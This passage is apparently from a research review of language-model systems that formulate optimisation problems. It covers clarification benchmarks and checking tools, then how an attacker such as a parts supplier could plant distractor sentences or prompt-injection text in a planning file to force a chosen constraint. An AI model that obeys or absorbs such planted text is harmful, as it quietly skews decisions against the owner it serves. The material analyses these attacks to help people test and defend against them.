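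The tasks hide 178 facts, and 158 of them are important enough to change the problem or make the formulation materially wrong. A simulated user answers only what the system asks. The system gets credit for a fact if it asks about it, or explicitly checks an assumption about it, before declaring itself ready to formulate the problem. Treating an unconfirmed value as settled counts as a *silent assumption*.

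In the version shown here, the system offered three possible answers to each question, and the user could write a correction if none fitted.

| Language model | Runs that recovered every important fact | Questions per run | Silent assumptions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 2.9 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.6% | 2.4 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.9% | 2.2 | 0.66 |
| GLM-5.1 | 43.4% | 2.0 | 0.71 |

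Open questions without suggested answers gave similar results. Opus 4.8 again did best with 58.3%, but it still started formulating without an important fact in about two runs out of five.

Ge and colleagues also built InterOPT, which keeps a list of gaps during the conversation. Before each question, the language model looks for missing elements such as objectives, limits and time boundaries, and can add up to three gaps to the list. It then drafts three questions about open gaps and selects one. With DeepSeek V4 Pro and suggested answers, this raised the share of successful runs from 50.6% to 67.5%, but the number of questions rose from 2.4 to 10.0. Ten questions is a lot for tasks with fewer than two hidden facts on average, though a client may accept that many for an expensive decision.

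InterOPT helped less with open questions, where success rose from 47.2% to 53.8%. An interview method adapted from ORPilot, another system, reached 58.3% with about the same number of questions. InterOPT stopped too early in 41% of its open conversations. This was a bigger problem than asking several things at once, which it rarely did.

OR-Clarify scores the conversation, not the resulting optimisation model, and its simulated user never gives a false answer. Its tasks leave facts out but add no distractors. A tester could add "Last year the workshop sold 50 chairs" to a task and count the questions about it. One question might be sensible, but a system that also asked how many windows the workshop has would waste the client's time and, more seriously, might use up its questions before reaching the facts that matter.

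### Checking the finished optimisation model

Other systems look for errors after formulation. *VeriSimpl* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) compares each draft of an optimisation model with a language model's answers to simple questions about the original description. It writes up to ten drafts and uses the solver to create the questions.

For each constraint in a draft, the solver looks for three plans that satisfy all the other constraints. One stays below the limit, one meets it exactly and one breaks it. The language model then judges from the original description whether each plan is allowed. If the constraint is right, the model should accept the first two plans and reject the third.

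Suppose a draft for the workshop contains the spurious constraint y ≤ 50. The solver might propose a plan that breaks it, with 10 tables and 51 chairs. This plan takes 71 hours and 61 units of wood, so a language model that reads the description correctly will allow it. That answer contradicts the draft and exposes the spurious constraint.

To check the objective, the system gives the language model all the values in the draft's best plan except one and asks for the missing value. With 20 tables and 60 chairs, the language model should calculate a profit of 2,600. A draft that uses 35 instead of 40 as the profit per table gives 2,500, which doesn't match. The system also asks the language model to solve the whole problem without the solver. It then chooses the draft that best matches the language model's answers.

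The scores below are averages over NL4Opt, NLP4LP, IndustryOR and ComplexOR, a small set of 17 problems from research and industry.

| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with direct prompting | 56.6% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy with retries after error messages | 59.1% | 67.9% |
| Accuracy with VeriSimpl | 65.5% | 72.8% |
| Accuracy when every check agreed | 91.5% | 78.5% |
| Share of correct answers for which every check agreed | 34.2% | 23.0% |

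A user can have more confidence in an answer when all the checks agree, but they all agree for only a minority of correct answers. Both language models are old, and the main evaluation used ordinary benchmark problems without distractors.

The example with 51 chairs suggests that the method could remove constraints caused by a distractor, but only if the language model reads the distractor correctly when checking. Suppose a sentence misleads the model in 20% of readings. If mistakes in drafting and checking were independent, the model would make the mistake in both steps only 4% of the time. But if the wording causes the mistake, the second reading will often repeat it, and the figure could approach 20%. Abdul Rahman and colleagues found such shared errors among their own failures, including a misunderstanding of "start time" in a shift schedule. A second language model might help, since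 different models went wrong on different questions in the test with random letter strings.

A missing constraint is harder for VeriSimpl to find because it bases its questions on the constraints in the draft. If the draft has no wood limit, no question tests that limit directly. VeriSimpl may still find the error by accident, for example if the solver returns a solution with 100 chairs to test the labour limit and the language model detects that there is wood for only 80.

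*OptArgus* presents a detector that also looks for missing elements. It checks the mathematical formulas against the description, which can reveal a weakened rule, and the solver code against the formulas, which can reveal a missing constraint. Separate agents examine the objective, variables, constraints and code, using a list of 83 error types. A coordinating agent chooses which of these agents to consult and combines their findings.

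The researchers tested the detector on 484 correct formulations, 1,266 with inserted errors and 6,292 written by language models and labelled by operations research experts. Compared with a single agent doing the whole job, the detector raised fewer false alarms on the correct formulations, located the inserted errors more accurately and was better at detecting the language models' own errors. For some language models, the experts found errors in up to 31.1% of the formulations with the right optimal value, and answer matching would miss these errors.

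All three sets treat the description as correct and test for errors in the formulas or code, so the results do not show how the detector handles distractors. Checking for missing elements could even cause false alarms. If the detector mistook last year's sales of 50 chairs for a limit, it would report a correct formulation as incomplete.

### False statements that pass every check

VeriSimpl and OptArgus both check the optimisation model against the description, so they can reveal where those two differ but not where the description differs from the real workshop. In this table, the workshop always has 100 hours of labour and the checks work perfectly.

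| Hours in the text | Hours in the formulation | Check against the text | Recommended tables, chairs | Result in the real workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | Pass | 20, 60 | Earns 2,600 |
| 100 | 90 | Fail | 10, 70 | Earns 2,500 |
| 90 | 90 | Pass | 10, 70 | Earns 2,500 |
| 120 | 120 | Pass | 40, 40 | 20 hours short |
| 90 | 100 | Fail | 20, 60 | Earns 2,600 |

The check catches a misread figure but not one that is false in the description, even though both can lead to the same plan. A better language model would not fix this, because an accurate reading of the false sentence still gives 90 hours. Adding more agents would not help either if they all read the same text.

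The last row shows a conflict between correcting a description and checking against it. If a system like AMAO restores the true figure of 100, a check against the original text reports an error. The check could use the corrected text instead, but then it would also approve any wrong correction.

Finding a false statement requires evidence from outside the description, such as a staff rota, a second person's account or a plan that the workshop has already carried out. Suppose the workshop made 20 tables and 60 chairs last month with the same staff and hours. That plan takes 100 hours, so it would break a 90-hour limit in the optimisation model, and the planner would know that either the limit or the record is wrong. If the description wrongly gave a limit of 120 hours, the plan would still fit, and somebody would have to check the rota to find the error.

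## What the tests say about a deliberate attacker

An *attacker* chooses text to move the solver's plan towards an outcome they want. Suppose a supplier of table legs contributes a page to the workshop's planning file, and the page leads the formulation system to add a requirement to make at least 25 tables. The solver's plan then changes from 20 tables and 60 chairs to 25 tables and 50 chairs. The supplier sells legs for five more tables, and the workshop earns 2,500 instead of 2,600.

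None of the tests that gave formulation systems distractors, reworded descriptions or faulty descriptions included a deliberate attacker. Their results are still relevant to attacks, but a low error rate is much weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

### What a security test has to specify

A system can withstand one attacker and fail against another, so a security test has to describe the attacker in four respects.

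| What to specify | Workshop example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Text the attacker controls | The supplier's page, but not the manager's note | Someone who also controls the note can change any figure |
| What they know | The products, but not the hours of labour | A minimum above 50 tables leaves no feasible plan, and the solver reports it |
| Number of attempts | One page a month, followed by an order | Each order shows whether the last attempt worked |
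| Plan they want | At least 25 tables | Many of the system's possible mistakes would not help the supplier |

The tester should also say what kind of text the attacker writes. If the supplier invents a minimum order, even a perfect formulation system would include it, and it would pass a check against the text, as with the false labour figure. The supplier could instead write something true but irrelevant and hope that the system mistakes it for a requirement. Or the supplier could put an instruction to the language model on the page, which is called *prompt injection*. Of these three, tests with distractors cover only the irrelevant text.

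The published tests on optimisation and constraint problems leave much of the description blank:

| Study | Text the testers changed | Adjusted after seeing results? | Plan they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pellegrino and Mauro | Setting and added sentences | Not reported | None |
| NLData2Opt | Extra columns in the data tables | Once | None |
| OPT-Engine | Wording, a constant, a few constraints | Not reported | None |
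| *The First Step of Decision Making* | The whole description | Not reported | None |

All four studies specify the altered text, but none limits what its writer knows or how many attempts the writer gets, and none names a plan that the text should produce. The testers knew the correct answers, which the supplier of the text might not, but they did not use them to aim for a particular outcome.

NLData2Opt comes closest to what an attacker would do, because its testers changed their irrelevant columns after the first ones did little harm. An attacker would do the same, then revise the columns again based on the new results.

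### From innocent distractors to chosen text

If innocent text can make a system fail, an attacker could cause the same failure by planting that text. For example, a system that mistakes last year's sales of 50 chairs for a limit produces the plan the supplier wants, and the supplier could have put the sentence about sales in the file on purpose. Pellegrino and Mauro found that two language models turned a vague remark about misalignment into constraints, so a planted remark could have the same effect on those models.

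Success on innocent text doesn't carry over, because an attacker selects what to write. Suppose a tester writes 20 sentences, and each one fools the system on 5% of the problems. The average loss is then 5%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 works on a particular problem depends on how the failures overlap:

| Which problems the sentences affect | Chance that at least one of the 20 works |
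|---|---|
| All 20 affect the same 5% | 5% |
| Each affects its own 5%, independently of the others | 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% |
| Each affects a different 5%, with no overlap | 100% |

There is little reason to expect independence, which is only a convenient assumption. Sentences with similar wording probably fail together, which lowers the attacker's chance of success. But an average can be a poor guide to the worst case. In the arithmetic test by Shi and colleagues, the language model was right most of the time, but it solved only 6 of 100 problems correctly with every sentence they added.

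A supplier who sees each month's order can also build on whatever worked, so later attempts may succeed more than 5% of the time. With only one attempt and no way to rehearse, the supplier can't find out which of the 20 sentences works and may do no better than 5%. Someone with a copy of the system could test all 20 in private and send only the best, even if the number of visible attempts were limited.

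An attacker may still fool a system that passed every test. If none of 60 randomly chosen sentences fools the system on a problem, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such sentences would (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). That is reassuring if a client adds remarks with no intent to mislead. But an attacker needs only one sentence that works, and can also write kinds of sentence that the tester never sampled.

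### Measuring the attacker's gain and the owner's loss

Accuracy treats every wrong formulation alike, although most of them are useless to any particular attacker. These four errors all reduce the workshop's reported profit to 2,500:

| Error in the optimisation model | Tables, chairs | Partial credit | Change in tables | Owner's real loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 25 tables | 25, 50 | 0.96 | +5 | 100 |
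| At most 50 chairs | 25, 50 | 0.96 | +5 | 100 |
| Earnings of 35 per table instead of 40 | 20, 60 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 hours of labour instead of 100 | 10, 70 | 0.96 | −10 | 100 |

Answer matching and partial credit score the four errors the same, but only two of them, the limits on production, help the supplier. The wrong labour figure costs the workshop as much as those limits do, but it halves the order for table legs.

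Partial credit also makes rare attacks very hard to detect. If the planted minimum gets into one plan in 50, the average score falls by less than 0.001, which a tester would dismiss as noise. The supplier still gets the larger order each time the attack works.

An attack can even leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose tables earned 60 each instead of 40. Every plan on the line from 20 tables and 60 chairs to 50 tables and no chairs would then earn 3,000. A planted minimum of 50 tables would force the plan with no chairs, and both scores would still be perfect. The supplier would sell legs for up to 30 more tables. The workshop's owner would lose nothing by the stated objective, but others might, such as suppliers of chair parts. Planning problems often have many equally good plans, especially when they assign similar people to similar shifts, so the scoring could realistically miss this kind of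 attack.

A security test should therefore measure two things. Let x⁰ be the plan from the original file and x¹ the plan from the file with the planted text. Let g be the quantity that the attacker wants to increase, here the number of tables, and f the owner's real objective. Then

shift towards the attacker's goal = g(x¹) − g(x⁰)

owner's loss = f(x⁰) − f(x¹)

For the planted minimum, the shift is 25 − 20 = 5 tables and the loss is 2,600 − 2,500 = 100. The tester calculates f with the correct figures and counts impossible plans separately, as in any test that scores the plan. If the owner is minimising a cost, the tester reverses the sign of the loss.

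The result the attacker wants can also occur by accident. A system that sometimes swaps two figures may recommend more tables without any planted text, and when several plans are equally good, the solver may happen to choose the one the attacker wants. The tester should therefore also run the original file several times, along with a version that replaces the planted text with a neutral sentence of the same length. The attack's effect is how much more often the result occurs with the planted text than with the neutral sentence.

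Testers can also overstate an attack's success rate by trying many sentences and reporting the most effective one. Suppose 20 sentences each work 5% of the time, and the tester tries each one ten times. There is about an 83% chance that at least one will work in two or more of its ten runs, and the tester might then report a success rate of 20% or higher for a sentence that is no better than the rest. The tester can avoid this by choosing the sentence in one set of runs and measuring its success rate in another. This is particularly important in security testing, where the aim is to find the most effective attack, because the highest measured rate tends to be inflated by luck.

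### Searched and unsearched edits

Mondorf and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much an attacker gains by selecting variations of a problem. They compared variations of word problems found by a search with equal numbers of random ones. The search changes details such as names and numbers, estimates how far the language model's response strays from its correct responses to the same type of problem, and keeps the variations with the largest deviations.

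On school maths problems, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B fell by 9.7% with random variations and by 17.6% with variations found by search. The accuracy of the much larger Qwen 2.5 72B fell by 2.2% and 9.0% respectively, so testing it with random variations alone would have shown about a quarter of the drop found by search.

These figures still understate the damage an attacker could do with the search results, because they average over every variation the search tried, up to 3,840 per problem, and an attacker would use only the most damaging one. In the search against Llama 3.1 8B, which kept the 16 most promising variations after each round, the model failed on all 16 by the sixth round for at least half of the 100 problem types. Llama 3.1 70B was the most robust model, with an average drop of only 2.3%, but on the hardest 5% of the searched variations it solved just 42%.

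That last comparison makes the language model look slightly worse than it should, because the measure of difficulty uses the model's response and so partly identifies failures that have already happened. But Mondorf and colleagues had the model always choose the most probable next token, so an attacker who found a text that caused a mistake could normally reuse it to cause the same mistake.

The search differs from an attack on a planning system in three ways. It reads the language model's internal state, which outsiders can do only with openly available models. It looks for variations that are hard for the model rather than steering it towards a chosen answer. It also changes the numbers, which can make the arithmetic harder, whereas a formulation system leaves the arithmetic to a solver. The extra loss may therefore be quite different for optimisation problems.

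Keeping a model's internal state secret may offer less protection than it seems to. For Llama 3.1 8B on the maths problems, a score based on the internal state ranked a wrong response as more difficult than a correct one 80% of the time. A simpler score based only on the response's wording did so 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Mondorf and colleagues also used the difficult variations for training. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on easier or harder variations that the original had failed, then tested the copies on new types of problem. On the hardest group of variations that the original had failed, the copy trained on hard variations solved 86% and the copy trained on easy ones solved 37%. But the test variations came from a search against the original model. An attacker would search against the trained copy, which might then solve fewer than 86%.

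A search against one language model may also produce text that disrupts others. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as agents in tasks such as customer service, deliveries and looking up facts. A separate language model added noise to the users' messages or to the output of the agents' tools. The researchers repeatedly adjusted this model's instructions to disrupt one strong reference agent as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. They give OpenAI's o3 as an example of such an agent. They then kept the instructions fixed while testing 24 language models.

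Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average. On one of the customer service benchmarks, noise in the tools' output had these effects:

| Language model, with reasoning | Tasks solved without noise | With noise in the tools' output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 87% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 61% |
| o3 | 70% | 57% |

If o3 was the reference agent, the noise did more damage to two language models it was not tuned against than to o3 itself. This would matter for the second item in the attacker's description, because the supplier could rehearse the attack without knowing which language model the workshop uses.

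But Wang, Chen and colleagues compare tuned noise only with clean tasks. They did not include a third group of tasks with untuned noise, so we can't tell how much of the 20.8% comes from the tuning. Some of the noise also consists of tools that fail to respond rather than planted text. The study supports the claim that noise tuned on one agent can coincide with large losses in others, but of the two studies, only the one by Mondorf and colleagues isolates the effect of searching.

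Separate scores for each kind of noise would help, because misleading output from a tool is closer to an attack than a broken tool is. But the published scores may contain copying errors, so they are not a safe basis for deciding which text most needs protection. For one group of tasks, every language model has exactly the same score with redundant tool output as with clean output. For the airline tasks, GPT-5.2's scores for four kinds of noise in users' messages reappear, in a different order, among its scores for noise in tools.

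### Voting among several agents

A natural defence seems to be having several agents formulate the problem and taking the most common result. In *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025) tested this on maths questions with six small or medium-sized open language models. Each "agent" was a separate attempt by the same model, and they took the most common answer from up to 25 attempts. The researchers altered the questions with random punctuation or spelling mistakes.

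Using 25 agents instead of one raised average accuracy from 65.8% to 77.4%, but the share of previously correct answers that the edits turned wrong hardly changed, except on some of the easier questions. Alavi and colleagues call this share the attack success rate, but it counts any wrong answer, whether or not it was the one an attacker wanted. Some answers would also have changed if the unaltered questions had been run again.

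The study has no opponent who reacts to the system, despite the word "adversarial" in its title, and Alavi and colleagues list this as a limitation. Only one set of edits, spelling mistakes aimed at important words, came from a search for damaging changes. The researchers took these edits from an existing benchmark and did not repeat the search against the six models in their study.

The targeted mistakes did only slightly more harm than the lightest punctuation noise, while ordinary spelling mistakes taken from Wikipedia's edit history did the most. The two sets of edits are too different to compare fairly, so this is only weak evidence that edits found by search don't always work on other models. The Wikipedia mistakes could damage the meaning of a sentence. In one printed question about a woman who eats three eggs for breakfast, "she" became "the", and the language model concluded that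 her ducks ate the eggs.

The result on voting is more useful. Alavi and colleagues suggest that the edits push all the agents towards the same mistake, so the vote repeats it. They did not measure how strongly the agents' errors were correlated, but the arithmetic shows why this would matter. Suppose a planted sentence causes the same spurious constraint in a fixed share of attempts at a problem, and all the other attempts are correct:

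| Attempts that adopt the constraint | Wrong result with one agent | With 5 agents voting | With 25 agents voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 85% |

Majority voting protects well against inserted text that misleads the model less than half the time, but it makes errors more frequent when the text succeeds more than half the time. Random noise often produces scattered wrong answers, which rarely win a vote, whereas a planted constraint tends to produce the same wrong answer every time. An attacker who knows about the vote will look for a sentence that misleads the model more than half the time. Testing only whether voting raises accuracy on noisy problems would not reveal this weakness.

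### Instructions hidden in long documents

Research on prompt injection usually does specify what the attacker wants. In *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), language models reviewed papers, screened résumés, reviewed code and summarised emails, while a passage in the document was meant to produce a particular result, such as a place on the shortlist. The study also measured how often that result occurred without an attack. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate ranged from 0% in the email task to 13% in the code reviews, where the attacker wanted a change approved. Without this baseline, the study would have counted approvals that the model gave anyway as successful attacks.

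The documents were thousands to tens of thousands of tokens long, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly used up to a few hundred. One defence had kept attack success close to 0% on those benchmarks, but on a set of 100 long papers, the attack succeeded every time. Liu, Jia and colleagues found that attacks worked at the beginning, middle or end of a document, and that a single passage could achieve several goals at once.

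The published comparisons mostly use small, open language models, so their percentages are weak evidence about the best current systems. Their general finding is that a defence can look almost perfect in one setting and fail completely in another. This matters for formulation systems because their benchmarks use short texts, while a client's file may run to many pages.

Protection against hidden instructions would still leave the workshop exposed to planted distractors. A filter can look for instructions to the language model, but a sentence about past sales or a minimum order contains none and belongs in a planning file. Similarly, a system that never confuses last year's sales with a limit might still follow a hidden instruction. A tester who wants to cover both has to run separate tests and report them separately.

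### Attacks on related systems

No published study appears to test what happens when an attacker plants text to change the plan a formulation system produces. Three searches of research preprints and one of the wider web found none, but they did not cover news reports, so they cannot rule out that such an attack has happened.

Work on formulation systems mostly discusses risks other than deliberate attack. *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (2026) warns that incorrect formulations or solver code can produce misleading solutions, and calls for human verification before anyone uses them. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) notes that sending a problem to an outside provider can expose sensitive descriptions, for example in medical scheduling or defence planning. This confidentiality risk also matters for attacks, because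 someone who has read the workshop's file knows which minimum is feasible.

*Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025) studies attacks on language models that improve the prompts of other language models. These "optimizers" have nothing to do with solvers. The attacker can plant harmful queries or take control of the feedback that guides the improvements. A formulation system that rewrote its own prompts in response to clients' comments could have the same weakness, and an attack might then affect more than one plan.

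The most similar attack targets programming assistants, which also write code. *MaPPing Your Model*, by Heibel and Lowd, describes an attacker who adds a small amount of text to the prompt for a programming task, which could make the assistant write code with security vulnerabilities. The supplier's attack doesn't need a vulnerability, so a security scanner would have nothing to flag. The line `subject to minimum: x >= 25;` is valid AMPL, runs without errors, and resembles constraints in many real planning problems.

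A person who checks the optimisation model might catch a constraint planted by an attacker if they can see where each constraint came from. COOPA quotes the sentence behind every element of the model. If a system like it also recorded who wrote each sentence, the manager would see that the minimum of 25 tables came from the company that sells the legs.
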